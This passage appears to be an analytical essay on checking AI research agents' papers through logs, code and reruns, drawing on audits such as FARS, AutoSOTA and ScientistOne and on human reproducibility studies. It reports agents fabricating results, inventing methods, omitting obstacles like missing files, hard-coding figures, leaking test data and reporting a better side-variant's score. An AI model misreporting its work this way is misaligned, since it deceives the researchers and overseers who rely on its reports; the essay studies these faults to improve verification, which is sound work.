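Those results come from models that developers have since replaced several times, and the evidence on later models is mixed. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours. Volunteer experts reviewed 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw outputs, and flagged integrity problems in 39 (27.9%). Of the 282 reviews, 21 described fabricated results and 22 described invented methods or baselines. These problems occurred even though the system's writing stage checks numbers against the source files. The 27.9% rate is much lower than the rate in MLR-Bench, but the two figures do not measure a trend because the systems, tasks and graders all differ.

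Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. They then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no hidden or misrepresented results in the final drafts. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

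Models can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

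Omissions are harder to catch from a report alone than fabricated numbers, which a reader can at least see and might doubt. If an agent could not find one of its data files, it could run the analysis on the rest and leave the missing file out of its report. Every sentence in the report could then be true and the main conclusion still unsupported.

### What a checker gains from logs and code

Luo and colleagues also measured how much easier it is to find faults when the reviewer has more than the paper. They tested four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by test score. For each, they assembled 200 agent-written projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the faulty ones.

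| What the auditor could read | Correct verdicts | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which probably describes a revised version of the study, reports overall accuracy of 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

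The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand, including the data leakage, because the two systems rarely or never committed them. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. False alarms are also a serious limitation. If only one project in ten had a given fault, an auditor with the rates in the table's second row would be right about fewer than one in four of the projects it flagged.

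Luo and colleagues' auditor read the code but did not run it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a program that both reads and runs the code. They tested it on 30 cases from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs: ten agent-run replications of published studies, ten agent-run projects on open questions, and ten repositories by human researchers. MechEvalAgent uses a checklist to assess whether the report matches the code, whether the results reappear when the experiment is repeated, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

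Three of the paper's authors independently completed the same checklists, with one person per case. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems they found, and 51 they had missed.

The human evaluators had the repositories and tried to reproduce the results, so the figure of 51 reflects what people miss even when they have the code, rather than what is invisible in the text. In another comparison in the study, which bears more directly on premise 2, Bai and colleagues tested one version of the evaluator that could read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human evaluators fell to about 45% on average.

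These restricted versions mostly erred by marking too many items as failed. An evaluator that has only the text can therefore be too harsh as well as too trusting. Part of the drop also comes from the test itself, since some checklist items require knowing whether the code runs, which nobody can establish from a report.

One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The shortcut made the agent's result look worse, so a reader checking only for inflated numbers would have had no reason to suspect it. In a blog post about *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe an agent that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove part of a system to see what changes, although its code showed that it had not. The IHDP claim has the same kind of fault.

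### How well judges do from the text alone

People and models can still learn a good deal from reading. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two papers' original authors also had little trouble judging the agents' attempts, and rejected both with scores of two and one out of six. One author objected that an agent had concluded that no usable signal existed after a few signals failed, which is a reasoning error that a reader can find in the text.

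Readers do worse when they have to predict which work is better or detect that a result is false. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested prediction by asking models to choose between 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would often produce a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model barely beat chance. Sarah Wang describes a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. TASTE tests judgments of how promising proposals are, and proposals have no results to falsify, so it is only indirect evidence about finished reports.

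Tests with fabricated work provide more direct evidence. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the setup. ARATest's developers also found that the language models they tested missed many planted faults.

High scores from automated reviewers are weak evidence that an agent's findings are true. According to *ScientistTwo* (2026), two automated reviewers scored papers by the agent system of that name higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. One of these reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave the FARS papers an average of 5.00 out of ten, while the human experts gave them 3.23. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and could inspect the artifacts, either of which may explain part of the gap. The Stanford reviewer also recommended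 accepting early drafts from Kirgis and colleagues' agents.

AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, which removes the bias that comes from knowing who wrote a paper. The developers of AI Scientist v2 submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. But when Chen and colleagues ran AI Scientist v2 on their own tasks, nearly all its papers contained faked results and methods missing from the code. The reviewers' scores don't show whether the workshop paper had the same faults.

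Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to discount these acceptances. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line of a paper. When it had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to detect AI-written contributions reliably.

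*MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports a blind comparison of AI-written and published accounts of rare disease cases. Each of 32 experienced clinicians read five pairs and tried to say which account was which. Twenty-six (81%) failed to identify the source consistently, the share expected from guessing. The clinicians also chose the AI's account as the stronger manuscript more often than the published one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the AI's accounts were false, but it supports the argument about lost signals, because these readers could not tell from the quality of the writing who had produced it.

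### Objections to the premise

People believe human papers on the strength of prose too, but if prose is weak evidence, it is weak whoever writes it. The ARA team found that human papers also leave many details underspecified. In Bai and colleagues' study, one of the human repositories had no code for two sets of experiments described in its paper. Treude and colleagues' argument is about human authors who write with AI.

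A written report is easier to trust when its author is human, because a human author usually has a reputation to lose and can answer questions years later. An agent may no longer exist in the same form after its next update. Human authors also write slowly enough for colleagues to learn whose work is reliable, while FARS finished a paper about every two and a half hours. These differences justify checking agents' work sooner and more often, but they do not show that human papers should be exempt from the same checks.

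A developer could try to rebuild that support by training its agents to be honest and compiling a record of accurate reports. The clean drafts in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that this is feasible. But a convincing record has to be long. If *n* independent reports all turn out to be accurate, the highest rate of misreporting, *p*, that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence satisfies

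$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs and their run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced three reports. Even if all three were accurate, the rate of inaccurate reports could be as high as 63%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 accurate reports in a row. That record would apply only to the model and instructions that produced it, and OpenAI's results show that a new version can be worse at disclosing obstacles even as it improves elsewhere. Honesty training would not prevent sincere mistakes either. Compiling a record also requires comparing reports with artifacts, so agents would still have to supply the artifacts. A good record is a reason to check a sample of an agent's claims instead of all of them.

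A harder objection to answer is that checking a claim takes more than the report but doesn't require running anything. Luo and colleagues' auditor gained more than 20 percentage points in accuracy by reading logs and code. The experts who reviewed the FARS papers found invented methods by comparing the text with the files. A static check, which means reading the code and configuration without running them, works well for questions about what an agent did, such as which data it loaded or whether the method in the report appears in the code at all.

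Some problems emerge only when someone tries to run the experiment. In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, the evaluator discovered while trying to reproduce the work that the author had never explained how to select the data. Still, requiring every checker to run every artifact would often be excessive. Premise 2 still holds, because a reader who asks for the logs and code is no longer relying on the report alone. Inspecting them without running the code may then be enough for many claims, if the logs are complete and the supplied code produced the reported numbers. Checkers usually test that last condition by rerunning the code.

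## What a successful rerun does and does not show

Premise 3 is that a successful rerun is good reason to believe a claim. Suppose a checker runs the code behind the IHDP claim and gets the reported error of 0.1539. The checker knows that the code produces this number, but not whether it implements the method in the report, and in this case it did not. A reader who works on treatment effects would also want to know whether propensity features improve the estimates, on this dataset or any other, and the match provides little evidence about that.

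Research by humans gives some idea of how much the answers to these questions can differ. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports how teams of researchers reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals. The paper calls a claim computationally reproducible if the original data and procedures give the published result, robust if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if new data give the same result. The teams reproduced 85% of the results. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

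*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims against new evidence, and 151 (55%) held up. The two projects covered different papers and fields, so their rates of 85% and 55% are not directly comparable. Still, a reproduction rate is not the share of findings that are true.

A rerun doesn't test the author's data or measure of success, and even a fresh run usually keeps the same measure. The narrower question of whether the code matches the report is easier to study, and researchers have now studied it in agents' work.

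### The audit of AutoSOTA

Shen and colleagues could not verify 92 of the 188 repositories that AutoSOTA's developers had released. Of these, 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model file, ten had no source code and three had no report. The researchers set all 92 aside and did not count them as inconsistent.

They audited the remaining 96 by hand, with some help from AI. Three Claude models read each repository and listed possible faults, and three of the paper's authors checked the lists against the code. The team also inspected the repositories where the models had found no faults. Agents reran the experiments in isolated environments, and the team read the records of those runs and repeated some of the failed ones.

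Shen and colleagues found at least one fault in 28 of the 96 repositories, without counting failures to reproduce a number.

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| The main steps of the algorithm differ substantially from the description | 10 |
| Test data or labels leak into training, tuning or the choice of seed | 7 |
| Reported settings are missing from the code or fixed at arbitrary values | 4 |
| A method or module in the report is absent from the code | 4 |
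| A module exists but has no effect when the program runs | 1 |
| The reported figures are written into the code | 1 |
| The code uses synthetic data, or a small subset, in place of the reported dataset | 0 |
| Other problems, such as missing dependencies or exposed credentials | 6 |

A repository can have several faults, and the seven specific categories add up to only 27. At least one of the 28 repositories must therefore be included solely because of an "other" problem, which may not be a mismatch between report and code.

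AutoSOTA had no recorded cases of substituted datasets, whereas agents in MLR-Bench often used made-up data. AutoSOTA starts from published code that already runs on real data, which probably gives an agent less reason to invent any. The seven leaks are more surprising, because Li and colleagues had given AutoSOTA a supervisor agent to block gains from leakage or from breaking the evaluation rules. Some of the leaks may have been in the human authors' code before AutoSOTA changed it.

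The reruns recovered the reported numbers in 33 repositories. Eight of those 33 also had a fault.

| | No fault found | At least one fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Reported numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

So 24% of the repositories that reproduced had a fault, against 32% of those that did not. Before any rerun, a checker who picked one of the 96 at random would have had a 71% chance of getting a sound one. After a successful rerun, the chance rises to 76%. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a successful rerun multiplies the odds that the code is sound by

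$$\frac{\Pr(\text{reproduces} \mid \text{no fault})}{\Pr(\text{reproduces} \mid \text{fault})} = \frac{25/68}{8/28} \approx 1.3$$

With only 96 repositories, the data cannot rule out a multiplier of one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between 24% and 32% runs from about 26 percentage points in favour of the repositories that reproduced to 11 points against them.

Rerunning the code only weakly separated sound work from unsound work, partly because most failures had practical causes, such as a broken evaluation script or a missing file, which can affect either kind just as easily. The sample is also unusual, because all the repositories came from one system, whose task is to raise the score of code that already works, and the audit left out almost half of what that system had released. Another agent could have a very different rate of faults.

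### Other evidence of the same gap

In a second audit, *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five systems each write three papers on each of five problems from computer systems research. They reran the submitted solutions on the official evaluator to check the reported scores. They also had language models compare each paper's method section with its code, counting a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

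For a system called DeepScientist, the scores reproduced in 11 of the 12 papers that the team could test this way, but the described method matched the code in only five of 15. Of the ten mismatched papers, at most three were on the problem that the score check excluded, and at most one was the paper whose score failed to reproduce. So at least six papers, more than half of the 11, had a reproducible score but described a method that didn't match the code. AI-Researcher had fewer reproducible scores (nine of 12) but many more accurate descriptions (12 of 15).

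The team's own system, ScientistOne, checks each claim in a draft against its source before it releases the paper. All 12 of its scores reproduced, and 14 of its 15 method sections matched the code. The other paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Its score still reproduced exactly.

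The gap is more certain than the exact rates, because people checked only a sample of the language models' verdicts on methods and the team was comparing its own system with rivals.

Human authors' papers can have the same problem. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes agents that checked 133 tables and figures for the STAI-X 2026 conference, using a checklist in which authors explained how to reproduce each result. One paper's checklist gave instructions for assembling a table from saved results. In a later test, three agents followed those instructions without rerunning the experiments behind the table. An agent with a blank checklist recalculated the table from the supplied datasets and got the same values. It then read the code that had generated those datasets and found a different threshold from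 the one in the paper.

An artifact standard asks the author to supply the procedure for testing a claim. This saves the checker a lot of time, but a checker who follows the procedure exactly may never open the file with the mistake. In the conference's first round, three of the 48 checks that produced output led the agent to ask the authors for a clarification or repair. That is a low rate, but each agent had just 30 minutes per result and started from the authors' directions.

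### Why reading and running catch different faults

Shen and colleagues built their auditing program, ReAgent, to do both. For each claim in the report, it first records the method, dataset, settings and reported number, and looks for the matching code. It then plans experiments to test the claim, and a second agent runs them. The second agent may fix a file path or a software setting but may not change the method.

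The researchers compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and with a program that only reads code, which they adapted from Luo and colleagues' auditor. All three used the language model GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Auditor | Faulty repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Right about reproduction (of 96) | Right on both questions (of 96) |
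|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 28 | 66 | – | – |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 76 | 34 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 87 | 68 |

The reading-only program caught every faulty repository by flagging 94 of all 96 repositories. Luo and colleagues designed the original program for a different set of faults, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. ReAgent did much better than either rival, although 16 of its 39 flags were false alarms. Its developers also defined the benchmark's fault categories, which may have helped it.

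A rerun misses any fault that was already present when the author measured the result. If test labels leaked into training, they leak again in the rerun and produce the same inflated score. Code that prints a hard-coded result prints it again. Code that implements the wrong algorithm also reproduces the reported score, because that score came from the same code. ReAgent's reading stage caught seven of the eight faulty repositories whose numbers reproduced, while a rerun alone would have passed all eight.

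Reading the code has the opposite weakness, because code can implement a method faithfully without having produced the reported number. In Meng and colleagues' audit, AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that places language models on GPUs, but the program it submitted scored 22.79 when rerun. The higher score came from a variant that the system had tested in a side experiment. Someone who read only the submitted code could not have noticed the discrepancy. Meng and colleagues traced four of the system's seven failed score checks to this kind of selection.

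A rerun also has to run the original experiment, not a simplified version. Codex simplified the Anchorage experiment to save compute and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the gain. ReAgent confirmed the gain by running the official evaluation.

Automated readers also raise many false alarms on scientific code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an auditing product on SciCode, a set of research programming problems with numeric tests written by scientists. On whole problems, the product flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of a defect by only about 1.3. Some of the "defective" programs may have been correct, because other experts have found mistakes in SciCode's tests. Even so, rejecting every claim that an automated reader objected to would mean rejecting a great deal of good work.

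### A reviewer's case against rerunning

In neuromancer.sk's *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a reviewer who has served on artifact evaluation committees for three security and cryptography conferences since 2021 argues that rerunning an artifact and comparing its output with the paper adds relatively little. The reviewer thinks that, in the time available, evaluators have "a very small chance" of spotting a bug or data error that could invalidate the findings, and even less chance of catching an author who has faked the results.

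The reviewer has also seen artifacts pass every listed check even though the code was badly written and largely undocumented. Authors and evaluators have limited time, and a detailed reproduction guide takes effort that could have gone into making the code easy for others to build on. CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its Reproduced badge in 2025 and now focuses on reuse.

This is one person's judgment, but the economics and political science project supports it. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the articles, even though most of the journals had a data editor whose job included checking that accepted results reproduced. Some errors were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled main treatment variable, though not every error changed an article's conclusions. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, far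 longer than evaluators on the early artifact committees did, and they still believe they missed some errors.

An artifact can run successfully and still produce results that differ from the paper's, and comparing the two can reveal the mismatch. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's artifact. Using it on 23 software engineering papers, Baek and Pradel found 20 inconsistencies between the printed tables and the artifacts' output, in 13 of the papers. All 13 had earned a badge marking their artifacts as reusable. The badge does not certify that the results match, but people had evaluated every one of these artifacts, and nobody had publicly reported the inconsistencies.

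So careful reruns can find errors that evaluators miss. In nine cases the public artifact differed from the version behind the paper, in five someone had copied a number wrongly, and four were rounding errors. Only two errors came from a fault in the artifact's code or data. This small number is to be expected, because a bug that was present all along produces the same wrong number in the paper and in the rerun, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy.

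### What a rerun still rules out

The reviewer's argument is strongest against treating a badge as proof that the work is correct. A rerun has the more modest use of ruling out numbers that no program produced. An agent that invents an accuracy figure for its report will fail when a checker runs the code. An agent that reports the score of a different version, as AI Scientist v2 did, will also fail.

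An agent can still invent results inside the program. In MLR-Bench, for example, Chen and colleagues found code that simulated results, and a rerun of it could well have matched the report. An automated checker can also produce a match without redoing the computation. Artisan includes a component that inspects how each script obtains its numbers. When Baek and Pradel removed it, the number of scripts that copied existing results rose from two to 21 out of 60. A matching table is therefore evidence that the code produced the result only if someone has checked that the script did the computation.

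But in each of these cases, an agent can pass a rerun only by supplying a program that outputs the false result, and anyone can find the simulation, the copied table or the leaked labels in that program. Invented numbers in a written report may leave no such trace. The economists and political scientists found their errors because the journals had made authors publish data and code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes 28 cases in which an AI reviewer used a paper's source code to support or challenge a claim, including one involving a data leak that could not have been found from the manuscript alone.

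This benefit depends on publishing the artifact. neuromancer.sk points out that NDSS, a security conference, lets authors earn the Reproduced badge without releasing theirs. Readers of such a paper must rely on whatever the evaluators noticed in the time they had. An artifact standard that allowed this would lose much of its value, because most of the faults in AutoSOTA's repositories are ones that a rerun would not reveal but a later reader could find.

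Premise 3 is sound for the claim that a particular program produces a particular number, provided the checker confirms that the program computes it. The usual claim is that a described method achieves the number, and supporting that also requires a static check. The AutoSOTA audit gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between missed faults and false alarms. Relying on reruns alone would have meant accepting eight faulty repositories. Adding ReAgent's static check would have stopped seven of them, but ReAgent also raised false alarms on 16 of the 68 sound repositories, so someone would have to review the problems it flags before rejecting a claim.

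## How often reruns fail, and what a failure means

In the AutoSOTA audit, reruns failed for 71% of the faulty repositories and 63% of the sound ones, so a failure was very weak evidence of a fault. This weakens premise 4, that a failed rerun is informative about the claim. If reruns of sound work fail almost as often as reruns of faulty work, a rule that rejects all work whose rerun fails will reject a lot of sound research.

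One audit of one system can't show how common this is. Researchers have been rerunning human authors' code for more than a decade, with success rates from 20% to 77%. The rates are hard to compare because the standard for success ranged from compiling the program to reproducing the published numbers. Some checkers gave up after an hour, while others had weeks and could ask the authors for help. Most importantly, some studies included every paper they could find, while others included only papers whose authors had volunteered.

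### Papers that nobody had screened

Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, describe trying to get a prototype from a security paper whose analysis they thought they could defeat. The security paper's authors did not reply. Collberg and Proebsting tried to rebuild the system from the paper, but the paper used a variable it never defined. They then filed public records requests. The university's lawyers could not find a confirmed copy of the code, and wanted $2,263.66 to search for and release the security paper's authors' emails.

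This led them to run a larger test with a lenient standard. They checked whether an outsider could obtain the code behind a paper and build it, meaning turn it into a program that can start, but they did not check any results. Their team of students began with 601 papers from eight ACM conferences and five journals, mostly from 2012. They excluded papers that relied on unusual hardware or had no code behind their results, and some others so that no author would get more than one request, which left 402. The students looked for the code in the paper and on the web, and then emailed the authors. One assistant had 30 minutes to build any code they obtained. If that failed, another could take as long as necessary.

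The first assistant built the code for 32.3% of the papers within a time limit. A second assistant, working on the same code with no time limit, raised the figure to 48.3%, so the extra time alone increased the number of papers that passed by half. Including papers whose authors said the code would build with reasonable effort brought the figure to 54.0%.

Authors who could not supply code gave various reasons. One had lost the entire implementation when three disks crashed at once. Another said the only person who could operate the prototype was a student who had since left. Some worked for companies that owned the code, and others promised a tidier version later. A crashed disk is no reason to think that a result was wrong. An artifact standard would still reasonably exclude the claim because nobody can check it, but the exclusion would reflect missing evidence rather than a failed test.

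Some of the failures were probably the checkers' fault. Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* records a public recheck of an earlier version of the study. Volunteers could make only small, reasonable changes to the code, and had to fail any artifact that took ingenuity to build. They re-examined 36 papers whose code had reportedly failed to build, and built the code for 34 of them. The volunteers may have picked cases they expected to overturn, and some authors may have repaired their code in the meantime, so the same rate may not apply to the other 77 reported failures. Even if all 77 were genuine, the volunteers overturned 30% of the reported failures.

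A program that builds may still give the wrong answer. In *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) also compared the output with the published results. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and found code for 298. They spent up to an hour setting up or debugging each artifact and up to ten hours training a model. A result within 5% of the published figure counted as reproduced.

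Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run and 20% reproduced the paper's results. Most of the others ran but lacked a parameter or a file, or produced no output that anyone could compare with the paper. Only 11, about 4%, gave a different result.

Even those 11 may not be false claims. Some projects called for months of training, but the team evaluated whatever model it had after ten hours, so an undertrained model could have missed a figure that the full procedure would reach.

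The team later repeated the exercise for papers on all topics at four other security conferences. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, covers 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023, of which 579 came with artifacts. The team got 35% of the artifacts to run, while 51% still did not run after an hour of debugging. Another 11% needed hardware or a licence that the team lacked, and 3% ran past the ten-hour limit. Only 10% of all papers, including those without artifacts, had code that ran. Both the 35% and 10% figures are correct, so anyone quoting either should say which papers it covers.

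### Authors who volunteered

The rates at conferences that run artifact evaluation look much better. D’Elia and colleagues give yearly figures for EuroSys:

| Year | Accepted papers | Papers taking part | Reproduced badges | Success rate among applicants for that badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 14 | 74% |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 20 | 77% |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 8 | 40% |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 12 | 72% |
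| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 21 | 75% |

Over the five years, an average of 58% of accepted papers took part and 28% earned the Reproduced badge. Excluding 2023, about 75% of applicants for the badge received it.

The 2023 figures imply about 20 applicants, roughly as many as in 2021, but far more of them failed. D'Elia and colleagues blame experiments that took too long, limited access to specialised hardware, and poor packaging. These problems all affected whether evaluators could carry out the experiments. Although the success rate nearly halved from the year before, nothing suggests that the claims in the 2023 papers were less reliable.

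The 75% figure also needs care, because authors decide whether to take part, whether to apply for this badge, and which of their claims the evaluators will test. They can also repair the artifact until the deadline. The rate therefore mostly describes people who expected to pass and had help doing so. Across the five years, the table implies that about 110 of the 293 accepted papers applied and about 35 of those failed. The share of accepted papers that were reproducible could be anywhere from 26%, if every paper that did not apply would have failed, to 88%, if they would all have passed. The EuroSys data cannot narrow that range. A compulsory rule would bring in the untested papers, and failures would probably become more common.

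Evaluation might also improve artifacts by making authors fix them, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues compared code release rates before 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee, with rates from 2020 onwards. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). This was a weak test because only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee during those years, and because the test measured whether code was available, not whether it worked.

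The follow-up has better data because two of its conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, had had committees since 2017. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was from 18 points worse to 27 points better. Olszewski and colleagues point to a difference in procedure. ACSAC's evaluators spend a month going back and forth with the authors, who have several chances to fix what is broken, whereas WiSec's committee just tries the submitted artifact and tells the authors the outcome.

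That explanation is plausible and fits what happens at EuroSys. But the two intervals overlap, so the study does not show that one committee works better than the other. Authors with good artifacts may also be more willing to submit them, which would make evaluated artifacts look better even if the committee did not improve them.

### Artifacts that had already passed

The most useful failures for judging premise 4 are those of artifacts that someone has already run successfully. These artifacts have produced their papers' main results at least once, so a later failure is not a sign that the authors made the numbers up.

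Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 artifacts of this kind from two conferences, ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS. Some artifacts were from 2020 and the rest from a recent year. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, explains that the team worked as an outside researcher would, using the published documentation and not contacting the authors. They could search the web and ask AI tools for help, and generally stopped after an hour.

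Twelve of the 97 artifacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Of the 85 complete ones, 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers could not easily get. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran and 19 did not. Only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later.

The ISI team could not run 54 of the 97 artifacts (56%), although independent evaluators had obtained the results from all of them. Among the 62 artifacts the team could properly attempt, the failure rate was 31%. The team did not assess whether the papers' claims were valid. Running an artifact is also easier than matching its results, so a rerun that had to match them would presumably fail more often.

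Olszewski and colleagues' follow-up included 22 artifacts with Reproduced badges, and about two-thirds still ran. Those that didn't usually needed unreleased data or equipment such as Android phones or an Apple AirTag. In their earlier study, they followed the authors' instructions for 19 USENIX Security papers with badges and reached the same result as the badge committee for 15. Most of the disagreements came from broken software packages or from files that the committee could access but the public could not.

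### Why reruns fail

In the 2023 study, the most common problem was software dependencies, the outside packages a program needs to run. Authors often did not record which version they used, and the current version no longer worked with their code. Some repositories from as late as 2022 relied on an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that standard tools could no longer install. In the follow-up, one project broke because another developer had changed the code it called.

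Missing files came next on the team's list. Artifacts lacked data, labels, trained models, or the script that prepared the data. Some called functions that were not in the repository. One artifact included the functions, the data and an outline, but the user had to write the experiment.

In 13% of the repositories, the file that should have explained how to run the code contained only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files, no directions, and a main program that did nothing because someone had commented it out. The follow-up suggests that documentation matters a good deal, since 47% of the artifacts with complete instructions ran (78 of 167), compared with 20% of those whose instruction file was empty. Careful authors probably also write better code, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

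A checker who has every file can still be stopped by a lack of hardware. One repository had clear directions for each step but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope. D'Elia and colleagues note that some systems experiments will run only on the authors' own machines, and that some institutions forbid outsiders to log in.

Other artifacts ran without errors but did not test the paper's claims. One paper claimed that its design made a system faster, but the program printed only "DONE!" and wrote no files. Over 65% of the repositories in the follow-up had unclear output. Many were tools or demonstrations that their authors never intended for checking the paper.

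Any of these problems can stop a checker from testing a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Two other causes of failure are more awkward because they can produce a wrong number even when the work is honest.

A rerun may give a different result even if the paper is accurate, because the authors may have published a different version of the code from the one they used. When Collberg and Proebsting asked authors about this, 83.1% of the 177 who answered said the versions were the same apart from minor bug fixes. A further 12.4% said they could still supply the right version, and 4.5% said they could not.

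Randomness can have the same effect. D'Elia and colleagues write that timings vary slightly even on a single machine, because room temperature affects the processor's speed. Machine learning adds random starting values and random splits of the data. Only 22% of the artifacts in the 2023 study split the data into training and test sets in a fixed way, and only 17% included the trained model. Without these, a checker has to train a new model and hope it is close to the old one.

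Olszewski (2024), in the conference talk *Well, It Worked on My Computer*, describes rerunning a prize-winning artifact for classifying website cookies. With the original data and trained model, his team reproduced the published results exactly. They then repeated the whole process, starting with data collection. Some of the websites no longer existed and a server crashed, so they ended up with less data, and the retrained model gave similar but not identical results. If the artifact had included only the code for collecting data and training the model, a strict checker might have marked a good claim as a failure.

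The last possible cause is that the claim is false. None of these studies can show how often that happened, because claims could also be false for artifacts that never ran or for those that matched. But the 2023 study does show that very few failures were of a kind that could count against a claim.

The proportion of failed reruns in which the report is wrong can be much higher for agents. The *ScientistOne* audit used an official evaluator that already worked, which eliminated most of the packaging problems, and the report was wrong in four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures.

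### What a failure is worth

How much a failed rerun should lower a checker's confidence depends on how often true claims fail too. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose that 20 of every 100 claims are false, that a rerun fails for 80% of the false claims, and that it also fails for 25% of the true ones. Then 16 false claims fail and so do 20 true ones, and the chance that a failed claim is false is

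$$\Pr(\text{false} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.80 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.16}{0.36} \approx 44\%.$$

A checker who rejected every failure as false would be wrong more often than right. Suppose better packaging cuts the failure rate for true claims to 5%. Only four true claims then fail, against 16 false ones, so the chance that a failed claim is false rises to 80%. Better packaging would also help a few false claims pass, but allowing for that lowers the figure only to about 79%. Almost all of the improvement comes because fewer true claims fail, since the rerun is no more thorough than before.

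Assuming that 25% of true claims fail is not pessimistic, since 31% of the badged artifacts that the ISI team could attempt did not run. The assumption that 80% of false claims fail is more doubtful, because a claim that rests on leaked test data, hard-coded numbers or a misdescribed method can still pass a rerun. If only 30% of false claims failed, along with 25% of true ones, a failure would raise the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to 23%. The AutoSOTA audit, with failure rates of 71% and 63%, was much closer to this case.

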